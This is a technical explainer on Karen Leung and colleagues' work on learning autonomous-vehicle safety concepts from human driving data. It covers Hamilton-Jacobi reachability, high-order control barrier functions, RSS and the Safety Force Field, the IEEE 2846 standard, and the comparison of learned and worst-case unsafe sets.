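# Karen Leung and colleagues on learning safety concepts for autonomous vehicles from human driving

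## How assumptions about other drivers decide what counts as safe

Whether an autonomous car is in a safe state depends on what nearby drivers do next, which the car cannot know. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) on a motorway and is about to merge into the lane on its right, where a human driver is travelling at the same speed, level with the car's rear wheels. If the human slows down, the car can merge. If the human speeds up to close the gap, the car must abandon the merge to avoid a crash. If the human swerves left without warning, the car may be unable to avoid a crash even if it has stayed in its lane. The positions and speeds are the same at the start of all three cases, so measuring them more accurately would not show whether the state is safe. The software's developers have to decide which of the human's possible actions the car must allow for.

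Karen Leung and her colleagues study how autonomous vehicles can decide what counts as safe. Leung is an assistant professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the University of Washington and works part-time for the chip maker NVIDIA. Her co-authors Sushant Veer, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone are NVIDIA researchers, and Schmerling and Pavone are also at Stanford University. In her workshop talk *Towards Responsibility-aware Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Leung described the key challenge as finding a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, given that their behaviour varies with the surroundings and with "informally-defined driving etiquette".

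*Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) defines the group's central term, the *safety concept*, as a pair of functions. Both take the state of the traffic scene, meaning the positions, headings and speeds of the vehicles and possibly facts about the road. The first returns a number for how safe the state is, and the second returns the set of controls that keep it safe. A *control* is what a driver or vehicle does at a given instant, such as steering and accelerating. The *ego vehicle* is the car being controlled or judged, and the *contender* is the other vehicle it might hit.

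An autonomous car already has software that predicts what other drivers will do and plans around those predictions. On their poster for the same paper, Leung, Veer and colleagues explain that the car also needs a separate safety check, because predictions are sometimes wrong and a planner may react too slowly to a split-second threat. That check needs a criterion for when and how to step in.

### Collision avoidance as a game

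The group builds safety concepts using Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability, which treats collision avoidance as a game between two players. It requires a function $\ell(x)$ of the joint state $x$ that is negative exactly when the two cars are in collision, such as the distance between their bodies, counted as negative when they overlap. It also requires a model of motion, $\dot{x} = f(x, u_A, u_B)$, which gives the state's rate of change when the ego applies control $u_A$ and the contender applies $u_B$, and the sets $\mathcal{U}^A$ and $\mathcal{U}^B$ of controls available to each.

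The ego then plays to keep the cars apart and the contender plays to bring them together. The contender also has the advantage of choosing second, in response to the ego's control. The solution of the game is a *value function* $V(x,t)$ that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\{0,\ H(x,t)\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = \ell(x).$$

Here $H$ is the rate at which the value changes as the cars move, when both play their best:

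$$H(x,t) = \max_{u_A}\,\min_{u_B}\ f(x,u_A,u_B)\cdot\nabla V(x,t),$$

with the ego choosing $u_A$ from $\mathcal{U}^A$ and the contender choosing $u_B$ from $\mathcal{U}^B$.

A computer solves this backwards in time. With no time left, the value of a state is $\ell$, which is negative if the cars overlap. One small step earlier, some states with a gap between the cars also become negative, because the contender can force an overlap before the step ends. The negative region grows again with another step back. Taking the minimum with zero prevents a value from rising as the horizon lengthens, so a collision at any moment counts, even if the cars have separated by the end.

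When $V$ is computed backward over a horizon of, say, a few seconds, its value at each starting state is the closest the two cars will come if both play optimally. The states with negative value form the unsafe set. $V$ also determines the ego's permitted actions, called *safety-preserving controls*, which are those for which $V$ does not decrease even under the contender's most damaging reply. A car that starts with a positive value and uses only these controls will avoid a collision over the horizon, provided the contender's real options all lie in $\mathcal{U}^B$ and both cars move as $f$ predicts.

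When $\mathcal{U}^B$ contains everything the contender's car can physically do, the result is the *worst-case concept*. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested it on a real car in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. They used a traffic weave, in which two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a short distance, as at a motorway junction. They described the pair of cars with seven numbers, divided the range of states into a grid of about ten million points, and computed the value function in advance, which took roughly 70 hours. On the road, the car only had to look values up, which it could do 100 times a second.

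Earlier controllers of this kind switched to the single best evasive action whenever the value function came close to zero. Leung and colleagues instead constrained the car's ordinary tracking controller to the set of safety-preserving controls, so that the car could keep following its planned path as closely as safety allowed. In tests, the car was nearly as safe as with the switching controller, as measured by the value function, and drove nearly as smoothly as with the unconstrained controller. The tests were gentle, though. The average speed was about 8 metres per second, and the other car was either a virtual one driven by joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled model.

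Two of the findings matter for the later work. First, the value temporarily dropped below zero under every controller, including the two that in theory keep it positive, which the researchers attributed to differences between the real car and its model. Second, in a simulation where the human's car stayed in its lane, the autonomous car still swerved away because it had started inside the unsafe set. When two cars travel side by side at similar speeds, the worst-case unsafe set extends sideways because the neighbour could turn in at any moment. Human drivers on a busy motorway spend much of their time in such states. By 2022 Leung and colleagues were calling it unrealistic to assume that another driver will use any control available, including worst-case ones.

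### Staying inside a safe set

The later work also depends on a second idea from control theory, which addresses the same problem for a single vehicle. A *control-invariant set* is a set of states in which a vehicle can stay forever by choosing suitable controls. For example, a car heading for a wall at speed $v$, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second squared, needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, or 25 metres at 20 m/s. The states in which the wall is at least $v^2/16$ metres away form a control-invariant set, because the driver can always stay in it by braking in time. A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s is outside the set, even though it has not hit anything yet.

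A *control barrier function* $b(x)$ describes such a set by a formula. It is non-negative on the set, and at each state some available control must satisfy

$$\dot{b}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(b(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. In words, the vehicle may approach the edge of the set, but the closer it gets the more slowly it has to approach, and at the edge it may not go further. For the wall, $b$ can be the distance left over after an emergency stop. Put $\alpha(b)=b$ and keep the speed at 20 m/s. With 45 metres to go, 20 are spare and the car may coast. At 35 metres it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 metres it must brake with everything it has. A steeper $\alpha$ would let the driver leave the braking until later.

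The choice of $\alpha$ captures something like driving style, and Leung and colleagues later fit it to human data. They use the game to account for uncertainty about what another driver will do. In their view, a barrier function handles this uncertainty poorly, so they did not want to use one as the safety concept itself.

### Different concepts as versions of one game

The worst-case concept is only one way to set up the game. In *Towards the Unification and Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021, revised 2022), Bajcsy, Leung and colleagues then took safety concepts that companies and academics had proposed separately and rewrote them as HJ problems. The concepts can differ in whether each driver tries to raise or lower the value, which controls each may use, and which states count as undesirable. The last choice can reflect more than geometry. For example, one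 could shape $\ell$ so that a head-on or side-on crash scores worse than a glancing one.

In their merging example, the unsafe set changes when the two cars have unequal control limits, even though the cars' positions are the same. If the contender loses some control options, the inner minimum in the equation can only rise or stay the same, so the unsafe set shrinks or stays the same. Removing options from the ego car can only enlarge the unsafe set or leave it unchanged.

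The motorway merge from the beginning illustrates the main candidates. Under **constant motion**, a state is unsafe if the two cars would eventually collide if each kept its current velocity and steering. Neither driver makes any choices, so there is no game to solve. By this test, two cars travelling in parallel at equal speed are safe indefinitely, however close they are, and the test gives no warning of a swerve until it has begun.

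At the other extreme, a planner using **forward reachable sets** computes every place the human's car could get to within the horizon and chooses a path for the ego that avoids all of them. The human's car has the same freedom as in the worst-case game, but, as Leung and colleagues explained in 2020, this approach ignores the ego's ability to watch the human and respond. In the game, the ego can swerve if the human does. Without that allowance, the region to avoid soon covers the neighbouring lanes, and beyond short horizons there may be no acceptable plan.

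**Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)** starts from law. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wrote it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. They build it from five rules of common sense, among them not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and treating right of way as "given, not taken". For one car following another, the minimum safe gap is

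$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max}}\right\}.$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars and $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time and must then brake at $a_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $a_{\max}$. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of one second, $a_{\text{acc}} = 2$ m/s² and $a_{\min} = 5$ m/s². If the front car can brake at up to 6 m/s², the safe gap is 47 metres. If it can brake at up to 10 m/s², the gap is 68 metres. If it might stop instantly, the gap is 99 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. A rear car that responds as the rule requires will never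 hit the car in front, provided that car does not brake harder than $a_{\max}$ or reverse.

In the HJ version of RSS, Bajcsy and colleagues leave out the response time for brevity. Each car then has only one permitted control in each direction, a fixed deceleration, so the equation no longer needs a maximum or minimum. They treat motion along the road and across it separately, and a state is unsafe only if it is unsafe in both.

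NVIDIA's **Safety Force Field**, described by Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, gives every road user a safety procedure. For a car, this means braking firmly to a stop while settling into its lane or holding a steady course. Each car "claims" a region of space and time bounded by this minimum braking and the hardest braking possible. Whenever two claimed regions are about to overlap, both drivers must carry out their procedures or do something at least as good. A claimed region does not expand while its owner carries out the procedure, and from this Nistér and colleagues prove that no collisions occur among road users who all comply. The proof does not cover collisions with road users who don't comply. As an HJ problem, this is a game with two minimisers, because the calculation searches for any pair of safety procedures that would end in a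 crash.

RSS and Safety Force Field can differ on whether a merge is safe. In dense, slow traffic, a driver often has to edge diagonally into the next lane before there is a full gap. Nistér and colleagues point out that a scheme rules this out if it checks safety along and across the road separately and requires at least one check to pass, because the car is clear in neither direction. RSS is such a scheme, as Bajcsy and colleagues describe it. Safety Force Field checks the two directions together and can allow the merge.

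The common framework turns a dispute over rival systems into one about the contents of $\mathcal{U}^A$, $\mathcal{U}^B$ and $\ell$, which seems more tractable. Bajcsy and colleagues say explicitly that HJ reachability cannot determine which concept is right.

### Who should set the limits

One answer is to write these assumptions down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that regulators should set the RSS parameters, because these in effect list what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. Anyone can read such a list and object to it. Written rules are also easier to use in formal proofs. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument, and proves that no collisions occur along the road under the model's assumptions.

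Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also sharply criticize relying on data. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and that society would accept a thousandth of that rate from machines. Demonstrating the lower rate by driving would take some 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. This is a strong argument against certifying a finished car by counting its miles, but a much weaker one against using data to choose the limits inside a formal model, as Leung's group proposes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' complaint that systems developed from data are opaque is harder to answer, because no public body has debated a limit fitted to recordings.

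In an overview of its forthcoming standard on the subject, the engineering association IEEE (2022) found only two such assumptions in existing regulation. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German rule lets a vehicle assume that the one in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

The standard, IEEE 2846, came out in April 2022. For common scenarios, such as following another road user or crossing an intersection with a blocked view, it lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume a limit, including the other party's braking, sideways speed and response time. It covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the overview defines as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate. The overview gives the limits as symbols, without values. A companion document, IEEE 3321,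 followed in April 2025 with guidance on applying the assumptions, including how to choose values. In its status report for May 2026, IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, with more scenarios and road users. The approved draft was already on sale, and the formal reissue was due that summer. NVIDIA, Waymo and Zoox are among the eight companies with a vote.

IEEE's working group states that complying with the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios. The standard also does not cover errors of perception and prediction. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard contains no procedure for assessing conformity, does not prescribe how the ego vehicle should behave, and does not ensure that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other.

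Bajcsy and colleagues think that fixed rules, however well agreed, miss responsibility and context. Responsibility is how much of the job of avoiding a collision falls to each driver. All but the most timid manoeuvres rely on other drivers to do their share, and rules tend to fix the shares in advance by prescribing what each driver does in danger. Context matters because crossing into the oncoming lane, normally irresponsible, may be sensible when one's own lane is blocked. Fog reduces what drivers can see and ice reduces what their cars can do, so either should change both the safety score and the permitted actions. The researchers hope that records of human driving contain answers that nobody has managed to write out as rules. Leung (2024), in *Towards trusted human-centric robot autonomy*, made the same point about robots in general, arguing that keeping a safe distance hinders fluent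 interaction, yet people avoid one another in crowds with little trouble.

It is less clear what kind of data would be enough. In 2021 Bajcsy and colleagues doubted that logged trajectories would suffice, because a log records only what happened, not how safe the scene was, whether a driver's action was acceptable, or which alternative would have been better. They called for new datasets in which people answer those questions directly, with policymakers helping to list the kinds of scene to cover so that a limited labelling budget is spent on the most important ones. The 2022 paper uses logs of drivers who did not crash, without such labels, and assumes that reasonable drivers avoid getting into situations they cannot get out of.

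## Learning limits on drivers' actions from collision-free driving

In the 2022 paper, Leung and colleagues learn from recorded driving which controls a reasonable driver would use in each state, and then restrict the HJ game to those controls. They assume that reasonable drivers always leave themselves a way to avoid a collision. If so, every moment in a collision-free dataset lies inside a control-invariant set. So they look for a set that contains the data, together with the controls that keep a car in it. The limits must also fit the data tightly, because limits that allowed every control would be consistent with the data too.

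Leung and colleagues tried to learn only the limits that drivers set on their own actions when a collision threatens. Researchers who learn from human driving more often try to infer what the driver wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, they assume that a driver's actions maximise some reward, such as a weighted mix of progress, comfort and distance from other cars, and they search for the weights under which the recorded actions score highest. Leung and colleagues chose a narrower target because a driver's goals cover much more than safety. If a woman moves right to catch her exit, we learn that she prefers that exit, but we learn little about how hard she would brake to avoid a lorry. Their approach does not fully separate safety from other goals, since she may also brake early because she is in no hurry. The group returned to this problem in later work.

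### Why distance needs a second derivative

A car approaches a stopped lorry at speed $v$, with gap $d$ and acceleration $u$, which is negative when the car brakes. The obvious safety measure is the gap itself, $b = d$. An ordinary control barrier function limits how fast $b$ may fall, but $b$ falls at rate $v$, so the condition $\dot{b} \ge -\alpha(b)$ becomes $v \le \alpha(d)$. This does not contain $u$, so it cannot distinguish braking from accelerating. The earlier wall example avoided this problem because its barrier function, the distance left after an emergency stop, already depended on speed. Someone had to derive that formula, and doing so for two cars that both steer is much harder.

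Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, solved the problem by applying the barrier condition repeatedly until the control appears. For distance, twice is enough:

$$\psi_0 = b, \qquad \psi_1 = \dot{\psi}_0 + \alpha_1(\psi_0), \qquad \psi_2 = \dot{\psi}_1 + \alpha_2(\psi_1) \ge 0.$$

Keeping $\psi_1$ non-negative sets a maximum closing speed at each distance. Keeping $\psi_2$ non-negative limits how quickly the margin below that maximum may shrink, which depends on acceleration. A function $b$ for which suitable $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ exist is a *high-order control barrier function* (HOCBF). Xiao and Belta proved that if $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$ start non-negative and the car always uses controls that satisfy the last inequality, both stay non-negative. The guarantee requires that such a control is always available and, when the obstacle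 is another moving car, that the other car behaves as the calculation assumes.

Leung and colleagues call $\psi_1$ the *effective* barrier function because it serves the same purpose as an ordinary barrier function. It depends on speed as well as distance, though nobody had to design that dependence into it.

For the stopped lorry, let both functions be linear with the same slope, $\alpha(z) = pz$. The gap changes at rate $-v$ and the speed at rate $u$, so

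$$\psi_1 = pd - v, \qquad \psi_2 = -u - pv + p(pd - v).$$

Requiring $\psi_2 \ge 0$ gives a limit on the control,

$$u \le p^2 d - 2pv,$$

alongside the condition on the state, $pd - v \ge 0$. At a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 10 m/s, a slope of 0.5 gives $7.5 - 10 = -2.5$, so the driver must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. A slope of 1 gives $30 - 20 = 10$, which demands no braking at all. The slope expresses how late a driver leaves it.

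Xiao and Belta derived the same limit for adaptive cruise control, with a term for air and rolling resistance. They picked the $\alpha$ functions by hand, and their choice strongly affected the following distance. In their simulation, a car travelling at 20 m/s came up behind one travelling at 13.9 m/s and had to stay at least 10 metres back. After 20 seconds, it was within a millimetre of that minimum with linear functions, and about 13 metres further back with quadratic functions that had a much smaller coefficient.

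Leung and colleagues instead fit the functions to human driving data. They reason that all drivers are trying to avoid the same obstacle and differ only in how they avoid it. They can therefore keep $b$ as a fixed geometric function and learn only $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ from the data.

### Fitting the functions to recorded drivers

Suppose the data include a driver 30 metres from the lorry, at 10 m/s, who brakes at only 1 m/s². With a slope of 0.5, this action breaks the limit. The action is permitted only if the slope $p$ satisfies $30p^2 - 20p \ge -1$, which holds when $p$ is about 0.61 or more, but also when $p$ is below about 0.05. With a slope that small, the driver is already far outside the set, and the rule requires only a slow return. The state condition excludes these small slopes because it requires $p$ to be at least one third here. Fitting the slope therefore involves checking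 the state as well as the action.

For record $j$, let $r_j$ be the margin by which the recorded action satisfies the control limit, and let $s_j$ be the value of the effective barrier function. In the lorry example, $r = p^2d - 2pv - u$ and $s = pd - v$. Leung and colleagues choose the parameters $\mathbf{p}$ of the $\alpha$ functions to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\beta_1 \max(0,-r_j) + \beta_2 \max(0,\tanh r_j) + \beta_3 \max(0,-s_j) + \beta_4 \max(0,\tanh s_j)\Big] + \beta_5 \lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2.$$

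The $\beta_1$ term penalises every action that breaks the limit, in proportion to the excess, and the $\beta_3$ term does the same for states outside the set. If these were the only terms, steep functions would fit any data trivially. At $p = 10$, the limit in the lorry example is an acceleration of 2,800 m/s², which no driver could exceed. The $\beta_2$ and $\beta_4$ terms therefore add a small penalty for slack, and the $\beta_5$ term, known as regularisation, adds one for large parameters.

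The penalty on slack uses the function tanh, which rises roughly in proportion to its input for small values and levels off at 1, so a margin of 300 adds hardly more penalty than a margin of 3. A car that is far from obstacles and moving away from them therefore has almost no effect on the fit, which depends mostly on close encounters.

The table gives the loss for the single driver above, using the weights from the researchers' first experiment ($\beta_1 = \beta_3 = 1$ and the other three at 0.001).

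| Slope $p$ | Action margin $r$ | State margin $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.62 | 0.13 | 8.6 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 11 | 20 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 290 | 0.20 |

The minimum is at about 0.61, the smallest slope that permits both what the driver did and where she was. Over a large dataset, the same weights make the fit roughly estimate an extreme percentile, because one record that breaks the limit pulls the slope up about as strongly as many hundreds of records just inside the limit pull it down. The fitted limits can exclude rare behavior, but they will usually include behavior that appears in one record in fifty.

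None of the five terms ensures that a car can physically obey the fitted limit. With $p = 0.61$, the edge of the set at 30 m/s is 49 metres from the lorry, but a car that can slow by 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. The set therefore includes some states from which a crash is certain, which the premise was meant to exclude. Xiao and Belta discuss this conflict with braking limits and suggest scaling the $\alpha$ functions down until the car can comply. Scaling is less useful when the functions are supposed to match what people did. The problem is a good reason to take only the control limits from the fit and to judge states with the HJ game, which also accounts for what each car can physically do.

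### From a circular obstacle to the motorway

Leung and colleagues first tested their fitting method on simulated trajectories for which they knew the true $\alpha$ functions. They simulated a simple car, controlled by steering and acceleration, driving around a circular obstacle to a goal. A planner generated the trajectories using an HOCBF whose $\alpha$ functions were powers of their input, with exponents of 1.16 and 1.11. The researchers then fitted four forms of $\alpha$ to the trajectories: a power function like the true one, a straight line, a cubic, and a mixture of linear, cubic and tanh terms. When they ran the planner again with each fitted form, all but the cubic closely reproduced the original path.

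The cubic's failure is unsurprising, because the true functions were nearly straight, whereas a cubic is almost flat near zero and very steep further out, whatever its one coefficient. The success of the other forms suggests that the optimisation works and that the exact form need not be known in advance. It is not evidence that people obey a HOCBF when they drive, because the simulated driver was designed to obey one.

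For the motorway, the researchers replaced the circle with an ellipse around the car, 5.4 metres from centre to end lengthwise and 2.4 metres sideways:

$$b = \frac{\Delta x^2}{5.4^2} + \frac{\Delta y^2}{2.4^2} - 1,$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the two cars along and across the road. Both drivers now affect the gap, so the limit takes the form

$$G_A u_A + G_B u_B + F(\mathbf{p}) \ge 0,$$

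where $G_A$ and $G_B$ depend on the state, and $F$ on the state and the parameters. How hard the ego may accelerate thus depends on what the contender is doing at the same instant.

The data came from an earlier project on prediction. For *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, Schmerling, Leung and colleagues (2017) recorded 19 pairs of people in a driving simulator over 1,105 trials of about five seconds each. The two drivers had to swap lanes within 135 metres of straight road without talking. One car always started at 29 m/s, and the other at the same speed or 2 m/s faster or slower. The researchers chose starting positions that left it unclear who should go first. When the cars started level at equal speeds, the one in the left lane passed in front in 38 per cent of trials. The researchers used a simulator because open recordings of real traffic contained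 too few such encounters, and they added a speedometer, an engine hum and an alarm above 38 m/s to discourage "video game" driving.

The simulator recorded both drivers' actions, but Leung and colleagues treated the contender's as unknown because a car on a real road cannot detect another car's pedal inputs. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that produces a range of plausible outputs, to infer the contender's current control from the previous ten time steps. For each record, they considered all controls within three standard deviations of the average prediction and used the one that made the limit hardest to satisfy.

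This pessimism can make the recorded drivers look bolder than they were. If the lorry were a moving car, $v$ would be the speed at which the gap closes. If the prediction allows for the car in front braking at 2 m/s², the limit on the driver behind tightens by 2 m/s². The slope must then be 0.71 instead of 0.61 to permit her gentle braking.

The researchers compared linear $\alpha$ functions with the more flexible mixture and got their best results from the linear ones. The method therefore learned only two slopes from motorway driving, one for $\alpha_1$ and one for $\alpha_2$. These are easy to inspect, but they give a very limited description of how people avoid each other.

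### Does the absence of a collision mean the driving was safe?

A later theoretical result gives the premise some support. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations alone recovers the region from which hitting an obstacle is inevitable. This region is larger than the obstacle itself, and it can be inferred because an expert who never fails never enters it. They also tested this in simulation with about 200 routes around a circular obstacle. The inferred region resembled the one they computed by HJ reachability, and both were larger for a sluggish vehicle than for an agile one.

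The proof assumes an expert who never fails and whose demonstrations cover every safe state, and human driving data meet neither condition. Whether a collision is inevitable on a motorway also depends on the other driver. Drivers routinely travel side by side because they expect their neighbours not to swerve into them. So the premise can only mean that drivers avoid states from which they could not escape if others behave reasonably, but the method is still trying to learn what counts as reasonable.

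A more practical worry is that drivers may avoid crashes by luck. All the trials together amount to about an hour and a half of driving, and a careless driver will often get through that much without a crash, even if swapping lanes at speed is harder than ordinary driving. Drivers also have less reason to be careful in a simulator, where a crash injures nobody and a speed alarm is a weak substitute for fear. Leung and colleagues allow for outliers and noise by penalising violations in the loss instead of forbidding them. This helps with the occasional reckless moment, but not if half the drivers tailgate every day. If those drivers don't crash, their data will loosen the learned limits, so that tailgating counts as reasonable behaviour.

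Positive examples also only weakly determine where the boundary lies, because slightly bolder actions than those recorded might have been acceptable too. In the 2022 loss, the researchers set the weights on slack and regularisation, which control how tightly the limits fit the data. They regard learning from positive examples alone as a strength, since crashes are rare and collecting them on purpose is impractical. If negative examples are available from road logs or simulation, the researchers can add terms to the loss that push those examples outside the limits, but the published experiments use no negative examples.

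*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) describes several earlier attempts to create the missing unsafe examples. Robey and colleagues drew a region around the demonstrated states and labelled points near its edge as unsafe. Castañeda and colleagues trained a model to imitate the expert, simulated actions to which the model gave low probability, and labelled the resulting states as unsafe. Both methods treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, which seems a poor assumption for driving, because drivers leave many harmless actions unused.

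Yang and Sibai instead start from a reference controller that pursues the task without regard to safety, and label as unsafe the states that it would visit but the expert avoids. In four simulated tasks, including steering a car around an obstacle and flying a quadrotor, their barrier functions outperformed two earlier methods and performed almost as well as one trained with the true safety labels. However, if the expert departs from the reference controller for reasons unrelated to safety, the learned set becomes too conservative.

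Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, apply similar logic without knowing the equations of motion. They learn a local motion model from the demonstrations and use it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned a higher reward. If a demonstrator was acting close to optimally but did not take one of these trajectories, that trajectory probably broke a constraint. In simulated robot-control tasks, their method recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets, and it needed no unsafe data.

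Both methods are hard to apply to traffic because they require knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A robot's goal is clear from its task, but a motorway driver's reward is unknown, and she may pass up a gap out of politeness or inattention. Negative examples of this kind would again raise the question about drivers' goals that Leung and colleagues set out to avoid. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, by Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), also relies on observable rewards. Their method scores each action on expected reward and safety together, balancing caution against the pursuit of high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps.

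Better-chosen demonstrations might reveal more about the limits on drivers' actions. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) keep a statistical model of where the constraint might lie and use it to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. In simulations and on hardware, this located constraints more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. The approach would suit a driving simulator well, since the experimenter already sets the starting positions and could repeat the encounters that leave the limits most uncertain.

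Whatever data were added, the same pair of slopes would still apply to every driver and every condition. The 2022 functions take no input for fog, ice or the state of the brakes, although the group had earlier argued that context should count. Qadri and colleagues showed that the vehicle matters too, because a constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one needlessly cautious. Limits fitted to lorry drivers would therefore not simply carry over to cars.

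One alternative is to learn about each driver during the encounter. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that estimates the range of controls a particular human driver uses and widens or narrows its safety margin to match. In overtaking experiments, it kept making progress and stayed safe when the human-driven vehicle cut in abruptly. Unlike two fixed slopes, this estimate can adjust to an erratic driver, but the planner needs to observe some of the driving first. It can learn little from a driver who holds a steady course until he swerves.

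## Turning the learned limits into a boundary between safe and unsafe states

The fitted limit describes what a reasonable driver might do at one instant, but a safety concept has to cover the next few seconds. Leung and colleagues therefore solve the HJ game again with the limit as an added constraint, so the two drivers' controls must together satisfy $G_A u_A + G_B u_B + F \ge 0$ at every moment. In the learned concept, the ego has to escape only the most dangerous driver who respects the limit, rather than the most dangerous driver that physics permits, as in the worst-case concept.

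### Which driver has to satisfy the limit

When a rule limits both players' controls together, the player who moves second has to comply with it, because the first has already chosen. In the standard game, the contender moves second. If the researchers had simply added the limit to that game, they would have assumed that other drivers always compensate for whatever the ego does.

Suppose the ego is driving ahead of the contender in the same lane, and each car can accelerate at anything from −8 to 3 m/s². At this instant, the limit requires the ego's acceleration to exceed the contender's by at least 2 m/s². If the ego moves first, it can brake at 6 m/s² because the calculation assumes the driver behind will brake at 8, though a real driver may not react in time.

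Leung and colleagues reversed the order. The contender moves first and may choose any control to which the ego has a permitted reply, and the ego must then choose such a reply. In the example, the contender can accelerate at up to 1 m/s², because the ego can still answer with 3. In the worst-case concept, the contender would accelerate at 3. The new game replaces the standard $H$ with

$$H(x,t) = \min_{u_B \in \tilde{\mathcal{U}}^B}\ \max_{u_A \in \mathcal{U}^A(u_B)} f(x,u_A,u_B)\cdot\nabla V(x,t),$$

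where $\tilde{\mathcal{U}}^B$ contains the contender's controls that leave the ego a permitted reply, and $\mathcal{U}^A(u_B)$ contains those replies.

Leung and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows that, because of the shared limit, letting the contender move first makes the value the same or lower, and so the unsafe set the same or larger. This is the opposite of the usual effect in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, states that such a game can only have a first-mover disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who shows her hand first loses. By that rule, letting the contender move first should make the game easier for the ego and the unsafe set smaller.

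When a limit applies to two players' combined choices, the order in which they choose can change the result. Suppose the ego and the contender each pick a number from 0 to 1. The ego wants its own number minus the contender's to be as high as possible, and the contender wants it as low as possible. With no shared limit, both pick 1 whoever goes first, and the difference is 0. If the two numbers may not total more than 1, the first player takes 1 and leaves the other with 0, so the difference is 1 when the ego goes first and −1 when the contender does. Seeing the other player's choice gives no advantage in this game, because each number affects the difference separately, but moving first lets a player use up the shared allowance.

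The driving game has the same structure. In the group's model of motion, each car's controls add a separate term to the rate at which the value changes, so only the limit links the two players' choices. Without it, neither would gain by waiting to see what the other does. The proof starts with the ego moving first and changes the game in three steps. The first gives the contender every control that some ego choice would permit, which can only lower the value. The players' options are then independent, so the second step can swap the order of play without changing the value. The third requires the ego to satisfy the limit after the contender has chosen, which can only lower the value further.

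The order makes no difference in some situations, including the car-following example, where both the limit and the value depend only on the difference between the two accelerations. It matters when the limit and the value weight the controls differently, which can easily happen once steering is involved.

Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, independently showed that a shared linear limit can break the usual rule about moving second. They also proved that such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. The two-car problem is small, and because the limit and the rate of change are both linear in the controls, its solution always lies at a corner of the permitted region. Leung and colleagues check every corner, which gives an exact answer at each grid point but, they say, adds significantly to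 the computing time.

The standard game's guarantee against collisions within the horizon still holds with the learned limits, provided the contender always leaves the ego a permitted response and both cars move as the model predicts. The game also requires at least one pair of permitted controls in every state, which the fitting method does not ensure.

### How the unsafe set changes

Leung and colleagues compared four concepts for motorway driving over a two-second horizon. Besides the learned and worst-case concepts, they computed one, inspired by RSS and Safety Force Field, in which both cars brake as hard as they can without steering, and another in which both keep their current velocity. They considered speeds from 15 to 30 m/s and headings up to 72 degrees to either side of straight ahead. The table gives the results as percentages of all grid points.

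| Concept | Unsafe in total | Safe here, unsafe in the worst case | Unsafe here, safe in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 10.92 | – | – |
| Learned | 9.77 | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Braking | 11.92 | 1.52 | 2.52 |
| Constant velocity | 12.22 | 1.49 | 2.79 |

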